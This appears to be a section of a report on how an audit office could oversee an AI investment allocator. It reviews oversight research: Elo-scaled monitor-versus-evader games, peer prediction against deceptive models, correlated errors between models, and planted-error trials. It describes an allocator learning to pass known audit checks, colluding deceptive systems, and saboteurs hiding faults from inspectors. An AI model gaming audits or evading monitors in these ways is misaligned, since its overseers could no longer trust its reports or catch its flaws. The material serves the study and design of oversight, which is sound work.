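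Secrecy is also hard to combine with public audit. An audit office publishes its findings so that someone will fix the problems. The developer's staff can read its reports, which may also end up in the text used to train the next allocator. The office could publish its conclusions and keep its methods confidential, but over the years the conclusions would reveal much about the methods.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are better used in training and others better kept out of it. An audit office could sensibly release for training the findings that records prove, such as the two ports listed as property. Training on that finding teaches the allocator how the mandate defines infrastructure. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when they were rewarded for actually being correct.

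Findings that rest on judgment, such as an objection to a growth forecast, could stay out of training until an outside panel confirms them. A serious drawback is that the hardest errors would go uncorrected for longest. But auditors are also most likely to be wrong on these findings, and training on a wrong finding would make the allocator worse.

The office should also keep at least one method of checking to itself. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether an allocator had improved or had only learned to pass the known checks. The reserved method must be able to catch flaws that the known methods miss, so a second team with the same blind spots would not be enough.

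### Two copies of one allocator

If the allocator's retraining, budget or autonomy depends on clean audits, the office's past detection rate will overstate its future rate. An office could test this with two copies of one allocator. The developer would retrain both on the same market data, rewarding one for clean audits and giving the other no audit results. An outside panel would identify the flawed proposals from each copy, and auditors would review all the proposals without knowing which copy wrote them. The prediction would be wrong if auditors caught as large a share of the flawed proposals from the rewarded copy as from the other.

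The panel would need about 100 flawed proposals from each copy to reliably tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 40%. If one proposal in ten is flawed, the panel would have to read around 2,000. The allocator could write that many quickly from old market data, but reviewing them would be slow and expensive.

Like auditors, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were people with limited time who did not know that training had changed the system. But they had at most ten minutes and could not demand records. The two studies of debate training used AI judges and mathematics problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no definite answer, as with most investment proposals.

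None of these studies measured how quickly professional auditors would become less effective at auditing a system that learned from them. Their effectiveness would probably decline slowly if only a yearly budget depended on the audits, and much faster if the developer trained the allocator against a model that predicts the auditors' verdicts.

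## Larger capability gaps and shared errors

An allocator can become harder to audit even if nobody trains it on audit results. Its developer will presumably keep replacing it with more capable versions, while the auditors change little. Most of the experiments described so far tested a few pairings of supervisor and system, so they provide little evidence about how oversight changes as the difference in ability between the two, or *capability gap*, widens.

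### Rating overseers like chess players

In chess, the difference between two players' *Elo* ratings gives the expected result of a game. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the same scale to AI models that oversee other models. If the overseer's rating is E_o and the rating of the system it oversees is E_s, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_o)/400))

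Equal ratings give 50%, and a 100-point disadvantage gives 36%. At 400 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They then played the models against each other in four games and gave each model two more ratings per game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. They fitted lines to see how much of a gain in general ability carried over to each game. For example, if the overseen model had a 400-point lead in general ability, that lead might be worth only 200 points in a particular game, and the overseer would win 24% of the time.

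| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point general gap | Who improved with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| A judge decides between two debaters | 51.7% | Judges, but not debaters |
| A group looks for a hidden traitor | 13.5% | Both sides, the group faster |
| An inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Mainly the saboteurs |
| A monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% | Monitors, but hardly the AI |

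The success rates are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. They are also best cases, because Engels and colleagues assumed a chain in which a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still, and they chose the number of steps that worked best. Every step has to succeed, so in an even game, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6% (0.24²). A chain helps only if the rules favour the overseer. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, the chance of success across the same gap is 50% with one step and 58% with two.

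Debate seems to have held up best for two reasons. One is that both debaters gain from being more persuasive, so their gains cancel out. The other is that a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. A result of 51.7% is therefore close to no oversight. If auditors judged equal numbers of sound and flawed proposals with that accuracy, their detection rate would be only 3.4 percentage points above their false-alarm rate.

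In the hidden-fault game, more capable saboteurs won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked. The inspector was no more likely to miss a working fault when a more capable model had written it. So the low success rate doesn't show that better systems hide their flaws better.

### Records and limits

None of the games is much like an audit. The hidden-fault game comes closest, because the inspector reads a complete piece of work and decides whether something is wrong with it. But every program that reached the inspector contained a fault, so the game had no penalty for false alarms. The inspector also could not demand earlier drafts or ask a third party to confirm anything. In the simulated company, the monitor could act each month, but another AI model decided the consequences.

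An auditor with legal powers can change the oversight game between her and the allocator. For example, she can ask the custodian bank what two ports are worth, and the answer doesn't depend on whether she is cleverer than the allocator. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games that favour the overseer from the start and in which general ability helps the overseer more than the other side. A law could help by requiring the allocator to file its forecasts with the office before acting on them.

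Limits also work when the auditor lacks expertise. If the mandate caps any single unlisted purchase at 0.5% of the fund, wrongly approving a worthless toll road costs the fund at most 0.5%, however much more capable the manager is than the auditor. In software and text-game experiments, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used weaker overseers to keep an AI agent's rate of violations close to a chosen level, but their method needs a safe default action and violations that someone can observe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the human as a player who decides when oversight is worth the effort, much as an auditor chooses which of 200 files to open.

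### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports that a wide capability gap can make oversight easier. It uses *peer prediction*, a method that never asks the weaker party whether an answer is right. It works as follows.

1. Several AI systems answer the same question.
2. A small model estimates how likely one system was to give the answer it gave.
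3. The small model reads a second system's answer and estimates again.
4. The second system earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. The method repeats this for every pairing.

Suppose the question is how fast traffic on the toll roads will grow. The small model assigns a 20% probability to allocator B's answer, then raises it to 50% after reading allocator A's. A scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If A had given a misleading answer that lowered the probability to 10%, A would have scored ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69.

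Qiu and colleagues told some models to answer honestly and others to deceive, on questions from 85 subjects. A model asked directly to judge the answers did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times as large. The researchers explain this by comparing the small model to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one has to rely on the testimony, so honest and false testimony lead the weak juror to very different predictions.

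The advantage varied between pairs of models. A model with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. The figure was only 53% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored two copies of itself, and 44%, below the 50% expected by chance, when a 3-billion-parameter model scored a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The mathematical guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

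- The systems and the scorer share the same beliefs about how answers are likely to go together. With a large pool of systems and scorers, it is enough that their beliefs come from the same distribution.
- The scorer reports its probabilities honestly.
- No systems collude. Honesty is the best strategy for each system only if the others are honest.

In tests with four systems and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive systems scored worse when only one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were, which shows why collusion matters. Results were better with a smaller scorer, but Qiu and colleagues consider collusion an unsolved problem.

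The correlation between a model's average peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. Economics combines elements of both fields, which gives an audit office another reason for care. The scores were also much better at ranking systems across many questions than at identifying individual wrong answers. A ministry could therefore use peer prediction to compare allocators from several developers, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to object to one toll-road proposal.

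Peer prediction also rewards allocators for reporting their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can be wrong. If every allocator had learned the same faulty model of inflation, each one's answer would help predict the others', and all could earn good scores.

### An assistant from the same developer

An audit office that relies on an AI assistant faces a similar problem if the assistant and the allocator make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

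κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their full measure also uses the models' probabilities and which wrong answer each one chose. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is based on how often two models are both right or both wrong. Suppose the allocator is wrong on 20 of its 200 proposals, and an assistant that judges whether each proposal is sound is also wrong on 20. If their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of proposals. The table shows what happens as more of their errors overlap.

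| κ | Flaws both miss | Flaws the assistant catches (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | Assistant's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 90% |
| 0.33 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 90% |
| 0.67 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 90% |

All three assistants are equally accurate, but the first catches three times as many flaws as the last. An office that chose between them on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

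Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

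Buying the assistant from another developer would help, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models that both answered a question wrongly. In one set of results, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and two closely related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for other similarities, models from the same developer agreed about 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. The office needs a critic that is better than its auditors, but the most capable critics may be the most likely to share the allocator's mistakes.

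Both studies mainly used questions with fixed answers. An allocator's output is closer to a forecast, and models' forecasting errors may also overlap heavily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2ρ)/3). Averaging therefore reduces the error by only 8% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32% at 0.2.

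Polling many assistants is therefore a weak remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. An office with several assistants should probably not let the majority overrule a single assistant that disagrees, and could treat the disagreement as a reason to examine the records.

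A less accurate assistant can be the better choice. An assistant that correctly judges 80% of sound proposals and 80% of flawed ones, with errors unrelated to the allocator's, would catch 16 of the 20 flaws and raise 36 false alarms. That is 10 more flaws caught and 30 more false alarms than with the last assistant in the table, which is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more than three times as much harm as a needless objection.

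The office could measure the overlap in errors before it buys an assistant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer each question five times, then pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other to the same question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. The office could do the same for the allocator and each candidate assistant, though it would need questions with known answers.

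*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence against too much pessimism. Three AI models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step, and human experts checked them too. On most problems, each model was right about a larger share of steps when checking than when solving. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models recognised some of their own errors. The researchers suggest that a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks. But the reasons for expecting 2% traffic growth can rarely be judged simply valid or invalid, as a step in a proof can.

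### What AI systems can already do in finance

The largest gap at present may be in textbook knowledge. Investment analysts often take the CFA exams, which have three levels. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on mock versions of the third level, and many of the leading ones passed. The pass mark was 65%, averaged over multiple-choice questions and essays. By the end of the year, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and several others passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92% on written-answer questions. The paper concludes that such models exceed the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts. An auditor without financial training would already know less of this material than the models.

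Models are less dependable when the work has several stages. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on financial tasks and found that they handled applied tasks well but understood rules less reliably. Scores fell by 15.4 points when models carried out whole workflows instead of single parts. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on checking text, working with market data and writing analysis. Models with similar overall scores had different strengths, and specialised financial models wrote passable analysis but were poor at checking. A developer claiming that its system "matches a professional analyst" would therefore need to specify the task.

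Exam results are weak evidence of whether a system can allocate capital well. Exam questions have agreed answers, and share prices already reflect what most investors know. If every large investor can consult a model that has mastered the CFA syllabus, that knowledge alone gives none of them an advantage. A $2 trillion fund also moves prices when it trades, which no exam tests.

Trading experiments come closer, with mixed results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI agents could make money in live markets and often beat simply buying and holding, but no model was consistently best. One agent lost 39% on Tesla shares with one language model and gained 22% with another. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose agents. *Beta* means return from exposure to the market as a whole, and *alpha* means return beyond that. Some agents beat a fund that tracks large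 American companies, but a simple trend-following rule earned more than any of them. The agents earned just as much when the researchers removed the news headlines they were supposed to interpret.

These tests are also too short to measure skill. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days, about a fifth of a trading year. By the formula applied earlier to Norway's fund, a manager with a good information ratio of 0.5 would have an expected t-statistic of 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.2, over that period, well below the usual threshold of 2. Even a full year of a single run couldn't distinguish most of the models in the 2026 study. So nobody has shown whether AI systems allocate capital better than professionals.

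*LiveTradeBench* also found that models with high Chatbot Arena scores did not necessarily trade better. This matters for the Elo results because Engels and colleagues used the same scale for general ability. An auditor can't tell from an allocator's rating how hard its investment reasoning will be to check.

### After an upgrade

An audit method that works on one allocator is likely to catch a smaller share of flaws after the allocator is upgraded. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models on checking the work of 15 models and found that errors became harder to detect as the models producing the work improved. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Stronger models did so less often, so more of their errors lay in the reasoning.

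The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. An overseer who succeeds 70% of the time is about 147 points ahead of the system. If an upgrade adds 100 points to the system's skill at the task, the overseer's success rate drops to 57%, and a second such upgrade lowers it to 42%. But an upgrade in general ability may add fewer points, or none. In the hidden-fault game, more capable saboteurs were no better at getting a working fault past the inspector. Those faults were deliberate, however, whereas *Variation in Verification* studied ordinary mistakes, which are probably more common in proposals.

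The fund could still be better off after an upgrade, since the new version should make fewer mistakes. But the office might wrongly go on assuring parliament that it catches 70% of flaws. It would be slow to notice the drop, because reliably distinguishing 70% from 57% takes roughly 210 flawed proposals from each version. At 20 a year, that would take more than ten years.

In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience of validating AI systems for financial institutions. They recommend retesting a system on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios whenever its owner replaces the underlying model. For an audit office, the old allocator's known failures would be the least useful of these, because the new version may no longer produce them. The office has to measure its detection rate on the new version's mistakes.

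An office could test the prediction by repeating the blind comparison proposed for two copies of one allocator, this time with the old and new versions. The prediction implies that auditors would catch a smaller share of the new version's reasoning flaws, but about the same share of breached limits and misreported holdings, which can be checked against records. It would be wrong if, over several upgrades, auditors caught as large a share of reasoning flaws as before with no more false alarms. The outside panel that identifies the flawed proposals would also have to be able to find the new version's flaws. Otherwise it would miss the same ones as the auditors, and their detection rate would look better than it is.

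In an audit, as in these experiments, the overseen system can improve while the overseer stays the same. But most of the overseers in the experiments were AI models, and human auditors have no Elo rating for finance. Auditors can also adapt after an upgrade and use their legal powers to demand new kinds of records. The experiments on shared errors more closely resemble the situation of an audit office with an AI assistant, which would use one language model to judge another. But those experiments did not test proposals as long or as uncertain as the case for buying a toll road.

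## Planted errors: measuring what an audit office catches

Most of the tests proposed so far depend on an outside panel that reads proposals and works out which are flawed. An audit office could instead start with proposals that specialists consider sound and insert flaws into some of them. A *planted error* is a flaw inserted deliberately to measure how often reviewers find such flaws. Whoever inserts it knows immediately what is wrong with the proposal, whereas it takes decades of returns to show whether a fund's manager has skill.

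An audit office can also use planted errors to estimate how many real flaws it has missed, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose specialists hide 40 flawed proposals among a year's real ones, and auditors find 22 of them, or 55%. In the same year the auditors find 11 real flaws. If they catch real flaws at the same rate, there were about 11/0.55 = 20, and they missed about nine. If they catch real flaws at only half that rate, there were about 40, and they missed about 29. The estimate is therefore reliable only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones.

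### Changing one number in a company's accounts

In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) planted errors in the annual accounts of 43 large American companies to test whether AI models would notice them. After confirming that each company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement agreed on basic relationships, Panda changed one number by between 0.5% and 20%, up or down at random. Some changes made a column add up wrongly. Others made net income differ between two statements, or made last year's closing balance differ from this year's opening balance. Fourteen models from 2025 and 2026 received 62 altered sets of accounts and 43 clean ones, with a checklist of relationships to examine.

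| Checker | Altered accounts flagged (of 62) | Clean accounts flagged (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models | 62 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Ordinary program with 15 fixed rules | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, altered figures rounded | 49 | 0 |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts, so their near-perfect detection rates mean little. GPT-4.1's explanation for flagging Cisco's clean accounts was that cash, receivables and inventory added up to $18.2 billion, while total current assets were listed as $35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the simplified accounts it received left out Cisco's other current assets. Panda attributes 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms to real but harmless differences. The checklist may have encouraged these false alarms because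 it listed simplified sums, so other instructions might produce fewer. An auditor could make the same mistake with a summary table in a proposal if she didn't know what the table left out.

Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, flagged none of the clean accounts, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. Sonnet 4 was tested on only 43 clean accounts, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%. At that rate, it would object needlessly to about 15 of 180 sound proposals.

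Sonnet 4 found errors of every size, even those below 1%, which one would expect to be harder to find than large ones. This was partly due to a fault in the planting. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%. An office that plants errors has to check for such giveaways. It could ask someone to guess from appearance alone which proposals contain planted errors. If that person did better than chance, the planting would need more work.

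The size of an error affected whether the ordinary program caught it only through the tolerance Panda set. With almost no tolerance, the program caught 53% of the planted errors, whatever their size, because detection depended on whether it checked the relevant relationship. When it ignored discrepancies below 5%, a common rule of thumb for what matters in accounts, it caught 22%. Doubling the number of rules to 30 raised both detection and the false-alarm rate to 100%, the latter because the new rules failed on accounts with missing items.

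### What rules can and cannot find

A perfect score may only mean that the errors were easy to find. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark, also published as *AuditBench*. They planted missing rows, wrong numbers, invented rows and rows in the wrong category in 371 real financial statements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from 2023, compared samples of these statements with the transactions behind them. Both models accepted every correct statement and flagged every flawed one.

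But when a statement had a single error, GPT-4 pointed to the right row only 74% of the time. In 4% of cases it completed the whole task, which included citing the accounting standard and correcting the table. GPT models had generated the transactions and inserted the errors, which may have made the flawed statements easy to recognise.

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on real errors, using 1,000 inconsistencies that an automated rule-checker had recorded in company filings from 2021 to 2026. In each case, three agents with access to checking programs had to give both the reported figure and the figure that the rules implied. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), the agents succeeded in 87.7% of cases, while the checking programs succeeded in 86.7% without any AI model. In a sample of 300 cases, removing the programs cut the agents' success rate from 88.7% to 62.0%.

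AuditFlow can't supply a false-alarm rate because every case contained an inconsistency. A rule-checker had found all of these inconsistencies, so programs that apply similar rules were also likely to do well. The result still suggests that ordinary programs should check totals and limits so that auditors can spend their time on what no rule covers.

Checking a number against its source does not catch every error. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on questions about company filings. One question asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held. The correct answer was 2,854,645. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of one firm in the group.

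On questions about such group totals, about 91% of the models' figures matched their source, but fewer than half referred to what the question asked about. These rates come from only nine groups, and the models' search tool sometimes failed to retrieve the documents they needed. Specialists could plant a similar error by reporting one portfolio's infrastructure figure as the whole fund's. An auditor who traced the figure to its source would find that it matched, so to catch the error they would have to notice that it covered only one portfolio.

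A bad decision can also go unnoticed because it complies with a limit. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) ran AI trading agents in simulated markets where a separate program could reduce or block risky trades. With 51 American shares to choose from, models justified large positions company by company, even when the shares tended to rise and fall together. At a fund, two purchases could each stay below a cap but together amount to one large bet. Specialists could plant that flaw, and an auditor could find it by comparing the shares' past prices.

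### Finding a flaw and naming it

Reasoning flaws are harder to plant than wrong numbers, because an expert has to write something plausible but definitely wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. It tests eight models released between late 2024 and May 2025.

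For one set, experts wrote flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. At sorting correct solutions from flawed ones, the best model scored 0.80 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false positives and false negatives. The best score for identifying the first error in a flawed solution was 69%. GPT-4o sorted solutions about as well as some other models but was worse at identifying the errors. An auditor may similarly sense that something is wrong with a proposal without being able to write a finding they could defend in parliament.

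The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for a bad reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and the human baseline was 26%. Experts often disagreed about what the fault was, and an AI model did the grading, so both figures are rough. An allocator could also recommend a good investment for a bad reason, and an auditor who already agreed with the recommendation might not examine the argument closely.

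### Forecasts that contradict each other

An altered number in company accounts is wrong because the original was right, but a forecast has no correct original. If a specialist changes the toll roads' expected traffic growth from 2% to 3%, traffic may grow by 3%. Specialists can still plant mistakes that are already wrong when the forecast is made, such as discounting revenue that includes inflation at a rate that excludes it, which overstates the roads' value. They cannot plant a plausible forecast that will turn out to be wrong, and that may be the allocator's most expensive kind of error.

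Consistency checks can expose some bad forecasts even when nobody knows the right answer. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed them in their 2023 paper *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* as a way to test models whose answers people can no longer grade. They found, for example, that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse over time, although a record can only improve.

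Suppose the toll-road proposal gives a 60% chance that inflation will average more than 3% over the next ten years. A bond proposal from the same day gives a 55% chance that inflation will average 3% or less over the same ten years. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Whatever the right probability is, at least one of the two figures is off by 7.5 points or more.

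The auditor can't tell which proposal is wrong. If the chance of high inflation is really 60%, the bond proposal is wrong. If it is 45%, the toll-road proposal is wrong, and if it is 30%, both are.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions between forecasts by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. At the allocator's prices, a bettor could sell a promise to pay NOK 100 on each outcome, collect 60 + 55 = NOK 115, pay out NOK 100 whichever outcome occurred, and keep NOK 15. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, so the check is useful for comparing systems before the outcomes are known.

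However, an allocator that gave an event a 60% probability and its opposite 40% would pass the check even if the event's right probability was 20%. One that answered 50% to every question would also pass. A developer could also adjust the figures until they added up, without improving the forecasts. The check is most useful to an auditor as a source of findings she can defend without knowing economics, since two incompatible forecasts cannot both support the fund's decisions.

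### A trial with three groups of auditors

An audit office could measure its detection rate with a sandwiching trial. Its auditors would be the non-experts, and outside finance specialists would write the answer key and grade the results. The allocator has to know more finance than the auditors but still make mistakes the specialists can find.

1. The allocator writes proposals, and one team of specialists selects 120 that it considers sound.
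2. The team plants one flaw in each of 40 proposals. Records can expose half of these flaws, such as an omitted holding. The other half lie in the reasoning.
3. A second team reviews all 120 without knowing which ones the first team altered. The office replaces any planted flaw that this team finds defensible, and any supposedly sound proposal in which it finds a real flaw.
4. Auditors review the proposals under three conditions. They have the documents only, the documents and a chance to question the allocator, or the documents and a written critique from an independent AI system.
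5. The second team grades the verdicts without knowing the condition. An auditor gets credit for a flaw only if her objection names it.

The office would divide the auditors into three groups and the proposals into three batches of 40. Each group would review a different batch under each condition, so nobody would see a proposal twice and each condition would cover all 120 proposals. This would stop an unusually good group from making one condition look better.

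The rule about naming the flaw matters because auditors sometimes reject sound proposals. If they reject 15% of them, they would also reject about 6 of the 40 flawed proposals even if they noticed none of the planted flaws.

The allocator did not write the planted flaw, so it might correct the mistake when auditors ask about it, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. The office could instruct the allocator to defend the proposal as written, but an honest allocator wouldn't do that. It would be better to include some mistakes that the allocator made itself and would probably repeat.

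These invented results show how much such a trial could establish.

| What auditors had | Flaws found (of 40) | 95% interval | Sound proposals rejected (of 80) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 22 (55%) | 40–69% | 12 (15%) | 9–24% |
| Documents and questioning | 20 (50%) | 35–65% | 8 (10%) | 5–19% |
| Documents and critique | 31 (78%) | 62–88% | 12 (15%) | 9–24% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which Panda also uses. If auditors find a share p of n flaws, the interval is

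[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 22 flaws caught out of 40, this gives (0.598 ± 0.161)/1.096, or about 40% to 69%. An office with this result could not honestly tell parliament that it catches most flaws. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 380 planted flaws.

The interval also assumes the 40 results are independent, but results from the same auditor are correlated because some auditors are better than others. If that correlation is 0.1 and only three auditors take part, the 40 results carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 33% to 75%. With 12 auditors it would be about 38% to 71%, so the office should spread the work across many auditors.

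Comparing two conditions is easier because both use the same flaws. Suppose auditors found 19 flaws both with and without the critique, 12 only with it and 3 only without it. If the critique made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the critique probably helped. The trial is too small to show whether questioning helped or hurt.

The overall rate of 55% could also mislead. Perhaps auditors with only the documents found 16 of the 20 flaws that records could expose, but 6 of the 20 reasoning flaws. Those rates are 80% and 30%, and they average 55% only because the specialists planted equal numbers of each. If nine in ten of a real allocator's flaws lay in its reasoning, the same auditors would catch

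0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

The office should therefore report the two rates separately, even though each would have a wide interval.

### Why the score may be too high

Auditors who expect planted flaws may object more readily, especially because one in three proposals in the trial is flawed. Staff who normally detect 40% of flaws, like the reluctant auditor in the first table, could then detect 70%, like the probing auditor.

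The office could reduce this problem by hiding a few altered proposals in the ordinary workload, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their staff. Someone would have to withdraw each one before it led to a published finding or a real purchase. At ten a year, the office would need four years to collect 40 results, and the developer might have replaced the allocator by then.

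Specialists can also plant only flaws they understand. If an allocator surpassed every specialist, it might make mistakes that none of them understood, so a high score on planted flaws would provide much less reassurance that auditors could catch the allocator's own. A low score would still be informative, because auditors who miss flaws that specialists understand will probably miss subtler ones too.

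Real flaws may differ from planted ones even when people can understand both. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is always somewhat artificial. Panda points out that a fraudster may change several figures together so that the accounts still agree, whereas FinVerBench changes one. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using real enforcement cases and restated accounts to test whether AI models can identify misleading disclosures and types of misconduct, but such a collection can include only frauds that someone caught.

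An allocator's own mistakes may also be harder to find than planted ones. A planted flaw is one error in an otherwise sound proposal, so it may contradict the rest. If the allocator misjudges inflation, it will probably use the same wrong estimate in the revenue forecast, the discount rate and the comparison with bonds, so they will be consistent with each other.

Auditors will therefore probably find a larger share of planted flaws than of the allocator's own. The office could test this in the same trial by adding proposals that the specialists rejected in the first step because of the allocator's own mistakes. The prediction would be wrong if auditors found as large a share of these mistakes as of planted flaws of the same kind. If the prediction holds, the office could use the difference between the two shares to correct its estimate of how many real flaws it misses.

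The published benchmarks are a poor match for an audit because their checkers were mostly AI models and most of their material was company accounts or exam questions. The proposed trial would resemble one much more closely because it uses the office's own staff, the fund's mandate and proposals of realistic length. But as in any sandwiching experiment, the specialists would need more expertise than the allocator.
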